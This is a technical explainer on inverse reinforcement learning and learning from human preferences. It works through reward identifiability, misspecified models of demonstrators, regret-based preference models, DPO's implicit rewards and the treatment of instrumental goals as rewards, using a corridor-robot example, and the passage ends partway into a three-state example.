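*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the strongest guarantees so far for rewards that are linear in known features. With n demonstrations, the avoidable difference between the expert's and the learner's distributions of trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees gave 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations now cut the guaranteed error to a quarter instead of a half. The squared error in the reward weights shrinks at the same rate, counting only errors the demonstrations can reveal. The result holds even if no reward in the class fits the expert exactly.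 If one does fit and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can do much better.

Behavioural cloning with a given class of policies is equivalent to IRL in which the reward may be the log-probability of any policy in that class. IRL can therefore do better only if the designer knows something that restricts the reward, for example that it depends on a few features, and uses the environment to work out what follows from that restriction. When the dynamics are random, a finite set of demonstrations contains good and bad luck, and maximising the likelihood over rewards may then have several local optima. A min-max form of the problem, which looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, still has a single basin.

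These results assume that the learner can solve the soft Bellman equation. Kang finds that, for large problems with random dynamics, no established method combines a single gradient-based objective, proven convergence with neural networks, and recovery of action-dependent rewards without estimating the dynamics. Kang's group proposes a method that does, provided the anchor actions' rewards are known and several technical conditions hold.

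### Language models as demonstrators and learners

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce good responses, is behavioural cloning with tokens as actions. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, so a fine-tuned model also contains a reward for every token. They extract this reward, measured relative to a baseline, and use it to train the model further with reinforcement learning. The resulting models consistently beat the fine-tuned ones on instruction-following benchmarks.

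A language model turns its logits, or raw scores, into token probabilities in the same way that a soft policy turns soft Q-values into action probabilities. The logits can therefore serve as soft Q-values, and r = Q − γE[V(s′)] then gives a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this the "endogenous reward" and notes that it depends on the assumption that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and argues that pretraining builds a reward function for the logical consistency of the data.

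The mathematics supports less than that. With γ = 1, the rewards over a whole response add up to

log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

because the values in between cancel. For a given prompt, the endogenous reward therefore ranks complete responses by how probable the model already finds them. A fluent, common error can outrank a correct but unusual answer. The reward for each token is also partly arbitrary, since adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes the reward but not the model's predictions. Li and colleagues' use of a baseline matters for this reason: it can pick out what fine-tuning added from what was probable anyway.

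Other methods train a separate critic. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model reasons before it answers, and a critic compares its answer with an expert's and tries to tell which is which. The method trains both with reinforcement learning. Because it learns from questions and expert answers, it can teach reasoning where no program can check correctness. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies adversarial IRL to the expert's chain of thought to infer a reward for the reasoning process as well as the answer.

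Rewards learned in these ways are neural networks, which are hard to interpret. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search to keep and modify those that best explain the expert's trajectories. The resulting rewards trained strong policies in tests on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions, and Android phone tasks. A designer can read such a function line by line and may notice, for example, that it gives no reward for leaving through cell 1.

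## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward function

Suppose an observer has only seen the corridor robot go right, from every cell. Many reward functions explain this behaviour. The table gives five of them, with the reward for each of the six possible moves. The last uses the advantage function of the best policy as the reward.

| Reward function | 2 left | 2 right | 3 left | 3 right | 4 left | 4 right |
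|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 for cell 5 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bonus for each step right | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Advantage function | −7.1 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |

Going right is optimal under all five reward functions, but every other policy is also optimal under the first. The bonus for stepping right makes going right optimal only when combined with a penalty for stepping left. Without the penalty, shuttling between cells 2 and 3 would return 5.26, while walking straight to the exit would return 2.71. Any penalty above 0.71 makes going right the best policy again.

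Watching this robot for longer would not help, because it would only go right again.

### One reward function for every value function

A robot that sometimes turns back reveals more, because the frequency of each move shows how much worse one move is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much. Their demonstrator maximises its return plus an entropy bonus with weight τ, so it takes every action with some positive probability. The observer knows its policy π, the dynamics, γ and τ perfectly. The observer may then pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes π the best policy and v its value function:

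R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The formula comes from solving the soft Bellman equation for R, then replacing Q(s, a) − V(s) with τ log π(a | s) and V with v. Conversely, if R has this form, v is the only solution of the soft Bellman equation, so every choice of v is consistent with the equation.

Behaviour therefore reveals only the soft advantage, Q − V. It doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from the action's immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

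For example, the table shows how often a robot makes each move when it follows the soft policy for the original rewards, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. It also shows the rewards that follow from three choices of v, each with v = 0 at the exits.

| Move | Probability | v = 0 everywhere | v = 5 in cells 2, 3 and 4 | v = 8.42, 9.35 and 10.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 0.0006 | −7.42 | −2.42 | 1 |
| 2, right | 0.9994 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
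| 3, left | 0.169 | −1.78 | −1.28 | 0 |
| 3, right | 0.831 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4, left | 0.171 | −1.77 | −1.27 | 0 |
| 4, right | 0.829 | −0.19 | 4.81 | 10 |

All three reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. The last column contains the original rewards, but an observer could identify them only by already knowing the robot's values. Behaviour cannot determine the rewards because the corridor has six of them and the policy supplies only three independent probabilities, one per cell. That leaves three numbers free, or in general one per state.

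Economists knew this earlier. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that all reward functions consistent with a soft policy rank all policies in the same order in the environment where the observer saw that policy. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal instead, the reward functions that fit the full set of optimal actions have the same optimal policies but may rank the others differently.

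### Observing the agent under a second discount factor

To separate reward from value, an observer can watch two agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors or different dynamics. Each agent's policy gives one formula for R, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With many actions, this gives more equations than there are unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

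w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)], for every state and action,

has no solution in which both w and w̃ vary between states. (The tildes mark the second agent's discount factor, dynamics and values.) Such a solution would be a change to the rewards that neither agent's behaviour reveals.

One test used a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a program started from six random points reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true rewards. Given the policy for γ = 0.25 as well, it recovered the rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

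In the corridor, two discount factors aren't enough. Suppose the observer sees the robot's soft policy for γ = 0.9 and for γ = 0.5. That makes six probabilities for six unknown rewards, which looks sufficient. But now make these changes to the rewards:

- add 1 for taking either exit
- add 1.45 for moving from cell 2 or cell 4 into cell 3
- subtract 1.4 for moving out of cell 3

With γ = 0.9, one lap from cell 2 to cell 3 and back adds 1.45 − 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.19, and taking the exit afterwards adds 0.81, for a total of 1. With γ = 0.5, the lap adds 0.75 and the exit 0.25, which again makes 1. Every route from cell 2 gains 1 under both discount factors, so neither policy changes. A third discount factor, such as γ = 0.7, would reveal the change, because shuttling forever would then gain only 0.92.

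Changing the dynamics instead has a different limitation, because Cao and colleagues assume that an action earns the same expected reward in both environments. The corridor violates this assumption, since pushing right in cell 4 earns 10 when the door to cell 5 is open and 0 when it is locked. If rewards may depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under all dynamics, so changing the dynamics cannot reveal it.

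A deadline can also help identify the reward function, because an agent's behaviour on its last step depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward, while its earlier behaviour also depends on later rewards. Among other conditions, there must be a single number of steps after which the agent could be in any state.

All these methods are easier to apply to simulated agents than to people. An observer would have to find two people with the same goals and different degrees of patience, and know how patient each is. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may also be so close to redundant that a small error in the estimated policies produces a large error in the rewards.

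### Fixing one reward per state

The economists' assumption that one "anchor" reward per state is known removes the ambiguity. In the corridor, suppose the observer knows that going left earns 1 from cell 2 and 0 from cells 3 and 4. Rearranging the formula for R gives the values one by one:

V(2) = 1 − log 0.0006 ≈ 8.42

V(3) = 0.9 × 8.42 − log 0.169 ≈ 9.35

V(4) = 0.9 × 9.35 − log 0.171 ≈ 10.19

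The reward for going right from cell 4 is then 10.19 + log 0.829 ≈ 10, which is correct.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences between actions the model can fit. But a wrong anchor still gives wrong rewards. If the observer sets the reward for leaving through cell 1 to 0, the same calculation gives 9.19 for cell 5 and small penalties for the other steps to the right. These rewards explain the robot's behaviour perfectly, but if the door is locked, they give it no reason to leave through cell 1.

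### The locked door again

Suppose a program has learned the advantages in the first table as its reward function, and then somebody locks the door to cell 5. Under the original rewards, a robot in cell 4 should walk back and leave through cell 1, for a return of 0.81. If the robot uses the learned advantages instead, its choice depends on how the program stored them.

If it stored one number for each state and action, pushing right in cell 4 still earns 0. Walking back earns −1.9, then −1.71, then −7.1:

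−1.9 + 0.9 × (−1.71) + 0.81 × (−7.1) ≈ −9.19

Pushing the door forever returns 0, so the robot stays there.

Now suppose the program stores the original reward and adds the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal to the old V*, computed from the cell the robot actually reaches. In the open corridor, this gives the same six numbers. But a push that leaves the robot in cell 4 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so pushing forever returns −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Walking back still returns −9.19, which is better, so the robot leaves through cell 1. Both returns are 10 lower than under the original rewards, so the difference between them is still 0.81.

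The two versions differ only in the reward they give when the agent pushes right and stays in cell 4. That never happened while the door was open, so no demonstration from the open corridor could show which version is right.

The version that depends on the next cell is safe only if the discount factor stays the same, because its shaped rewards contain values that are correct only for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.1 and the door open, the best move from cell 2 under the original rewards is left. Under the shaped rewards it is still right, because every step right earns 0 and going left earns −7.1.

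### How small a change is enough?

Even a much smaller change in the dynamics than the locked door can matter. Suppose the door is open but the floor of cell 4 is slippery again, with an 80% chance of moving right and a true average reward of 8. Rewards of 1,010 for succeeding and −4,000 for slipping also average 8, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the chance of slipping rises from 20% to 21%, the true average falls to 7.9, but the average under the alternative rewards falls to −42.1, and a robot with those rewards turns back.

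Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, the reward functions that explained the earlier behaviour include some that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, unless actions never affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, and they can require absurd rewards, such as −4,000 for slipping. A method that favours small rewards, or rewards that depend only on the state, would not choose them. But the designer supplies that preference, and the demonstrations can't confirm it, though they can sometimes refute it. Cao and colleagues show that many policies are inconsistent with every state-only reward, so an observer can at least check whether a consistent one exists.

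### Goals or irrationality?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, and nobody has a complete model of how they do so. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats the way a person turns rewards into actions as a second unknown. It describes a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

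Any reward function can then explain any behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. These five pairs all send the corridor robot right:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 10 for cell 5, 1 for cell 1 |
| Minimises the return | −10 for cell 5, −1 for cell 1 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right, 0 for each step left |
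| Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere |

To help the robot, an assistant should open the door to cell 5 if the first pair is correct and lock it if the second is. Seeing the robot in more environments doesn't show which pair is correct, because each planner can account for the behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward function.

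The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, which is how scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy. Any pair that explains the behaviour therefore contains a complete description of the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
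2. The last three pairs in the table are easy to build from the policy. They need only a few extra lines of program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more lines. Every sensible explanation therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.

A goal and a planning method are shorter to describe than a list of what a person does in every situation, but this may not rule out the explanation with zero rewards. The shortest program for the person's behaviour may contain a goal and a planning method, and the explanation with zero rewards can use that program without counting the goal as the person's reward function.

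Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct explanation could be the shortest one. They therefore call their main propositions semi-formal and state them for "reasonable" languages, a notion that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

Another reply is that apparent biases may be the best use of limited time and brainpower, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. If so, a theory of efficient thinking would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this approach seems extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selected for.

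A third approach is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate cite an experiment in which Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. The method also required assumptions, such as that people are close to rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or planners that behaviour can't establish. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. Some of the assumptions can be weak. Assuming only that the robot does better than it would by tossing a coin rules out the second, fourth and fifth pairs in the table. The third pair, in which the robot's goal is simply to go right, remains. Under that explanation, nothing the robot does could be a mistake, so the explanation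 is useless to an assistant that should help people do better than they do alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning therefore depends on a model of the demonstrator that has to come from something other than the observed behaviour. That model will always be partly wrong, but the argument doesn't show that the method is hopeless.

### How wrong may the model be?

Skalse and Abate work out which errors the three standard models of a demonstrator tolerate. The Boltzmann-rational model is the exp(αQ*) rule from Bayesian IRL. The table assumes unlimited data.

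| Assumed model | The inferred reward has the right best policies if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann-rational | The demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only α is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | Only the entropy weight is wrong |

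A wrong α or entropy weight is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive number. The condition for the Boltzmann-rational model to find the best policies allows for many kinds of mistakes. But a person with a systematic bias, who usually makes the wrong choice in some situation, violates it.

Under any of the models, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to wrong conclusions about the rewards. Suppose the corridor robot has the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.1, so it goes left from cell 2. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for cell 1 will attribute this choice to a low reward in cell 5, of at most 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23, when the actual reward is 10.

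Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an observer to infer rewards that would produce very different behaviour. Suppose the robot always goes right and its discount factor γ is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer could infer the original rewards with 890 subtracted for entering cell 3 and 1,000 added for leaving it. With γ = 0.89, the two changes cancel, so these rewards still fit the robot's behaviour. With γ = 0.9, every visit to cell 3 gains 900 − 890 = 10, so a robot trained on these rewards would move in and out of cell 3 forever. Skalse and Abate prove that such results are possible with any error in γ or in the dynamics, however small. They find this surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

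Skalse and Abate also show that a slight error in the observed policy can lead to a very wrong reward, but their proof uses reward functions that are almost zero everywhere, which real demonstrators are unlikely to have. These theorems limit what an observer can guarantee, but they don't establish what typically happens. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced them.

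### People who change their minds

The standard models also assume that each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

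−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

After the person has bought the membership, exercising is one step closer, and the rest of the plan no longer looks worthwhile:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this reversal. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees that they would not exercise, and goes home without buying it. All three have the same rewards and discounting. Exponential discounting, with a constant γ, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

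An observer who assumes a constant γ will misread the naïve person. Under that assumption, buying the membership and then going home makes sense only if buying it is not unpleasant, so the observer has to assign the purchase a reward of at least 0 instead of −1.

Knowing exactly how the person discounts doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate prove this for noisy versions of all three types, in environments where episodes have limited length and the agent has some influence over which state comes next. Suppose a designer uses the inferred rewards in a machine that discounts by a constant γ. Unless γ equals the person's discount for the first step of delay, which is 0.5 in the gym example, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same human behaviour but different best policies for the machine.

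## Learning from human preferences: mistaking value or advantage for reward

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A program can instead learn from their judgements by showing them pairs of short clips and asking which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way on Atari games and robot simulations. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors who compared them saw less than 1% of what the agents did. The program fitted a reward model to the contractors' answers and kept refitting it as new answers came in, while the agent trained on the rewards the model predicted.

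Developers later trained ChatGPT and other language models on human comparisons too. What a reward model learns depends on what people judge when they compare. If they consider what will happen after a clip ends, the model may learn something closer to a value or an advantage than to a reward.

### The comparison loss

A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The reward model gives a number g(s, a, s′) to each step, and a segment's score is the sum of these numbers. The model then predicts how likely a person is to prefer segment 1 to segment 2:

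P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(score of 1 − score of 2), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, and Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. The loss for each answer is

−log P(the segment that the person chose)

The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses a segment that the model gave a 73% chance of being chosen, and 1.31 if they choose the other one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious.

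Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the loss, because two segments of equal length gain the same amount. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. But in a task that can end, such a constant can change the best policy, as it did in the corridor.

### Three models of what people judge

The loss works for any function g, so it doesn't determine what g means. The meaning of g depends on how people choose, and researchers have proposed three models of this choice.

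| What people judge | Score of a segment |
|---|---|
| Reward collected (partial return) | Σ r |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | Σ A* |
| Reward collected plus the value of the final state (bootstrapped return) | Σ r + V(final state) |

Christiano and colleagues assumed the first model. Knox's group proposed the second in 2022. It uses a segment's regret, which is how much less return its moves earned than the best moves would have. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people's preferences follow the second model but the learning program is built on the first. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues for the third model, in which V is the return the person expects after the segment, whether or not that expectation is correct.

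The models' predictions differ even for single moves in the corridor. The table's predictions are for people who know V* and discount the final state's value by one step.

| Comparison | Reward collected | Regret | Reward plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 preferred to left from cell 2 | 27% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Right from cell 3 preferred to left from cell 3 | 50% | 85% | 85% |
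| Right from cell 2 preferred to left from cell 4 | 50% | 87% | 50% |

In the first row, someone who counts only collected reward tends to prefer the wrong exit. The last two models agree in the first two rows because the two moves in each row start in the same cell. In the third row, both moves end in cell 3 without a reward, so the third model predicts indifference, while the regret model predicts a preference for the robot that made a good move.

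People seem unlikely to judge short clips only by the reward collected in them. A chess player who compares two sequences of moves will consider who is likely to win, even if neither sequence ends the game. Knox and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the regret model fits a set of human preferences better than the partial-return model does. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This suggests that people look ahead, but it doesn't show whether they judge by regret or by the value of the final state.

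### Using an advantage function as a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the program is designed as if they judge by collected reward. Both models of judgment add up one number per step and put the difference between the two segments' totals through the same logistic function, so the program fits the answers equally well with either model. But the function it learns approximates the optimal advantage function, A*, and the program then uses it as a reward function.

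If the approximation is exact, using it as a reward does no harm, because A* is the original reward after potential shaping with V*, averaged over the possible next states. The best actions get a reward of 0 and all others get less, so the discount factor used in this second round of training does not affect which policies are optimal.

Knox and colleagues point out that training on such a reward is unnecessary, because an agent that already has A* can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

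The detour becomes risky when the learned function contains errors, including the constant that doesn't affect the loss. Suppose the program learns the corridor's advantages plus 2. Each move to the right earns 2, and moves to the left from cells 2, 3 and 4 earn −5.1, 0.29 and 0.1. Walking to cell 5 returns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, while shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever returns 11.9, so the robot never leaves. If the program instead learns the advantages minus 5, every extra step lowers the return so much that the robot leaves at once through cell 1. A robot that takes the move with the highest learned number would go right in both cases, because adding a constant doesn't change which move has the highest number.

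Knox shows the same mistake in a hand-written reward function in a lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent that gets 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 otherwise can collect more reward by never arriving. An agent that gets 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 otherwise does arrive, but its reward function becomes wrong as soon as someone moves the goal.

### Agents that seek or avoid the end of an episode

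Knox and colleagues trace these failures to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In a deterministic task without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop with a positive total reward forever, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has to finish eventually. Errors in the learned function can therefore make the agent keep going when it should finish, or finish when it should keep going.

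To test this, they compared agents trained with the learned function as their reward to agents that took the action with the highest learned number. The 1,080 runs covered 90 small grid worlds, three training set sizes, two segment lengths, and answers with and without noise. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs, and the largest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal.

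The hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used to test it, so the test wasn't fully independent. But the reasoning about loops doesn't depend on the experiment. A bigger limitation is that a program generated all the preferences from the regret model, so the runs show what happens if people judge by regret but don't test whether they do.

Adding steps with a reward fixed at 0 after an episode ends partly solves the problem. Suppose people compare going right once from cell 4 and then resting for two steps with going right three times from cell 2. Neither segment contains a bad move, so people who judge by regret are indifferent. If every learned number before the end were too high by c, the first segment would score c and the second 3c, so the program could fit this indifference only with c = 0. In 30 grid worlds, adding such steps moved the highest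 learned number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

Knox and colleagues also found that Q-learning needed less experience to find good policies with the learned function than with the true reward. This may explain why the partial-return assumption has worked well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly. They still warn against relying on the assumption, because nobody can yet predict whether a learned function will contain a positive loop.

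### What a score for a response means

To train a chatbot from human preferences, developers have people compare two responses to the same partial conversation. Knox and colleagues treat a whole response as one action. The reward model scores it once, and the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses without considering later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

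Setting γ = 0 is hard to justify if the scores are rewards. When a user asks a vague question, asking what they mean gives them nothing yet but leads to a better answer on the next turn. With true rewards and γ = 0, the chatbot would learn never to ask. But if the people comparing responses judge by regret, the clarifying question gets a high score because it was the best move, and a chatbot that chooses the highest-scoring response will ask it. Knox and colleagues argue that this interpretation makes better sense of how developers trained ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2. The program is the same under either interpretation, and choosing one token at a time with PPO is just a way of finding a high-scoring response.

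The interpretation matters if a developer wants to train the chatbot over several turns. Adding up the scores would then mean adding up advantages plus an unknown constant for each turn, which could reward the chatbot for making conversations longer or shorter. The interpretation also assumes that people can tell which response will lead to the best conversation. A response that only seems promising would get a high score too.

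### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty and rearrange its formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. The comparison loss then depends only on the policy:

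−log logistic(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Here y₁ is the response that people preferred. Minimising this loss raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂, and the changes are largest for pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. The policy thus serves as its own reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the implicit reward.

The earlier example of five possible responses shows that this works. With β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of a correct response from 0.10 to 0.146 and lowered that of a wrong one from 0.25 to 0.134. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, as do the original rewards of 1 and 0.

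Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same idea to individual tokens. A language model's logits can serve as soft Q-values, and the soft Bellman equation gives

β log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is an advantage, with the KL penalty included in V*. DPO therefore learns an advantage for each token, although the 2023 paper's title says that a language model is "secretly a reward model". Summing these advantages over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt.

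This derivation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and end in a terminal state, whose value is 0. Under those conditions, the three models of what people judge all make the same predictions. But a response in the middle of a conversation doesn't end in a terminal state. If people take into account how the conversation will continue, the implicit reward will include the value they expect from the rest of it, just as an ordinary reward model would.

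In an example from the 2024 paper, a Reddit user asks whether to negotiate a job offer of $38,000. Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of the post so that it mentioned an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words, even though people had compared only whole summaries during training. This is encouraging, but it is one of only a few examples that Rafailov and colleagues inspected by eye.

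DPO doesn't train a policy to maximise the implicit reward, but a search while the model generates text can maximise it. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the rate fell, which is a typical sign of over-optimisation.

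The absolute level of the implicit reward means little. Its average over the reference model's responses equals −β times a KL divergence, so this average starts at 0 and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. DPO is then expected to make those responses less probable, even as they become more probable relative to the rejected ones.

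*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones trained on the same data with the same loss. Across six language models, the implicit reward models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not cover. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens, so raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

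One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must also learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires a route to visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a correct one.

### Means and ends

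Knox and colleagues' results concern people who judge by regret, but the same mistake can be much worse if people judge by the value of the final state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains the mistake in terms of terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

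De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the difference o makes to other outcomes that the person values

Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even though its intrinsic value r is 0. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A system that records 6 as the reward for vaccination would still favor vaccinating her if she were immune, and it would not account for the value she would place on other ways of avoiding the flu.

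De Font-Reaulx says that inverse reinforcement learning makes this mistake. That is true of a system that treats each choice in isolation. A system that models Miriam as planning ahead can attribute her choice to the flu, but behaviour alone is often not enough to tell whether that explanation is right.

### Comparing single steps recovers the value function

Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual way of learning from comparisons can produce a value function exactly. They assume that rewards depend only on the state, and that people judge by collected reward plus the value of the final state, while the program is built as if people judged by collected reward alone.

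1. A person compares two steps from the same state s₀, one to s and one to s′. The scores are r(s₀) + V(s) and r(s₀) + V(s′). The first terms cancel, so the person prefers the first step with probability logistic(V(s) − V(s′)).
2. The program adds up its learned rewards for the two states in each step, which gives r̂(s₀) + r̂(s) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(s′). It therefore predicts a probability of logistic(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)).
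3. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The logistic function never gives the same probability for two different inputs, so r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′).
4. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant.

The program thus learns the wrong function even though it fits people's answers perfectly, and more data of this kind would not reveal the mistake. With longer segments, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

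### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues use a small MDP to show how much damage this can do. The agent can choose "move" or "stay" in the first two of three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0, and "move" leads to the instrumental state with a small probability ε. Otherwise the agent remains where it is.
- In the instrumental state the reward is −1, and "move" always leads to the goal state.
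- In the goal state the reward is M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The objective is the average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state on each round, then one step in each of the other two states. It earns 19 in about 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average.

| State | True reward | V*, relative to the common state | Proxy reward |
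|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

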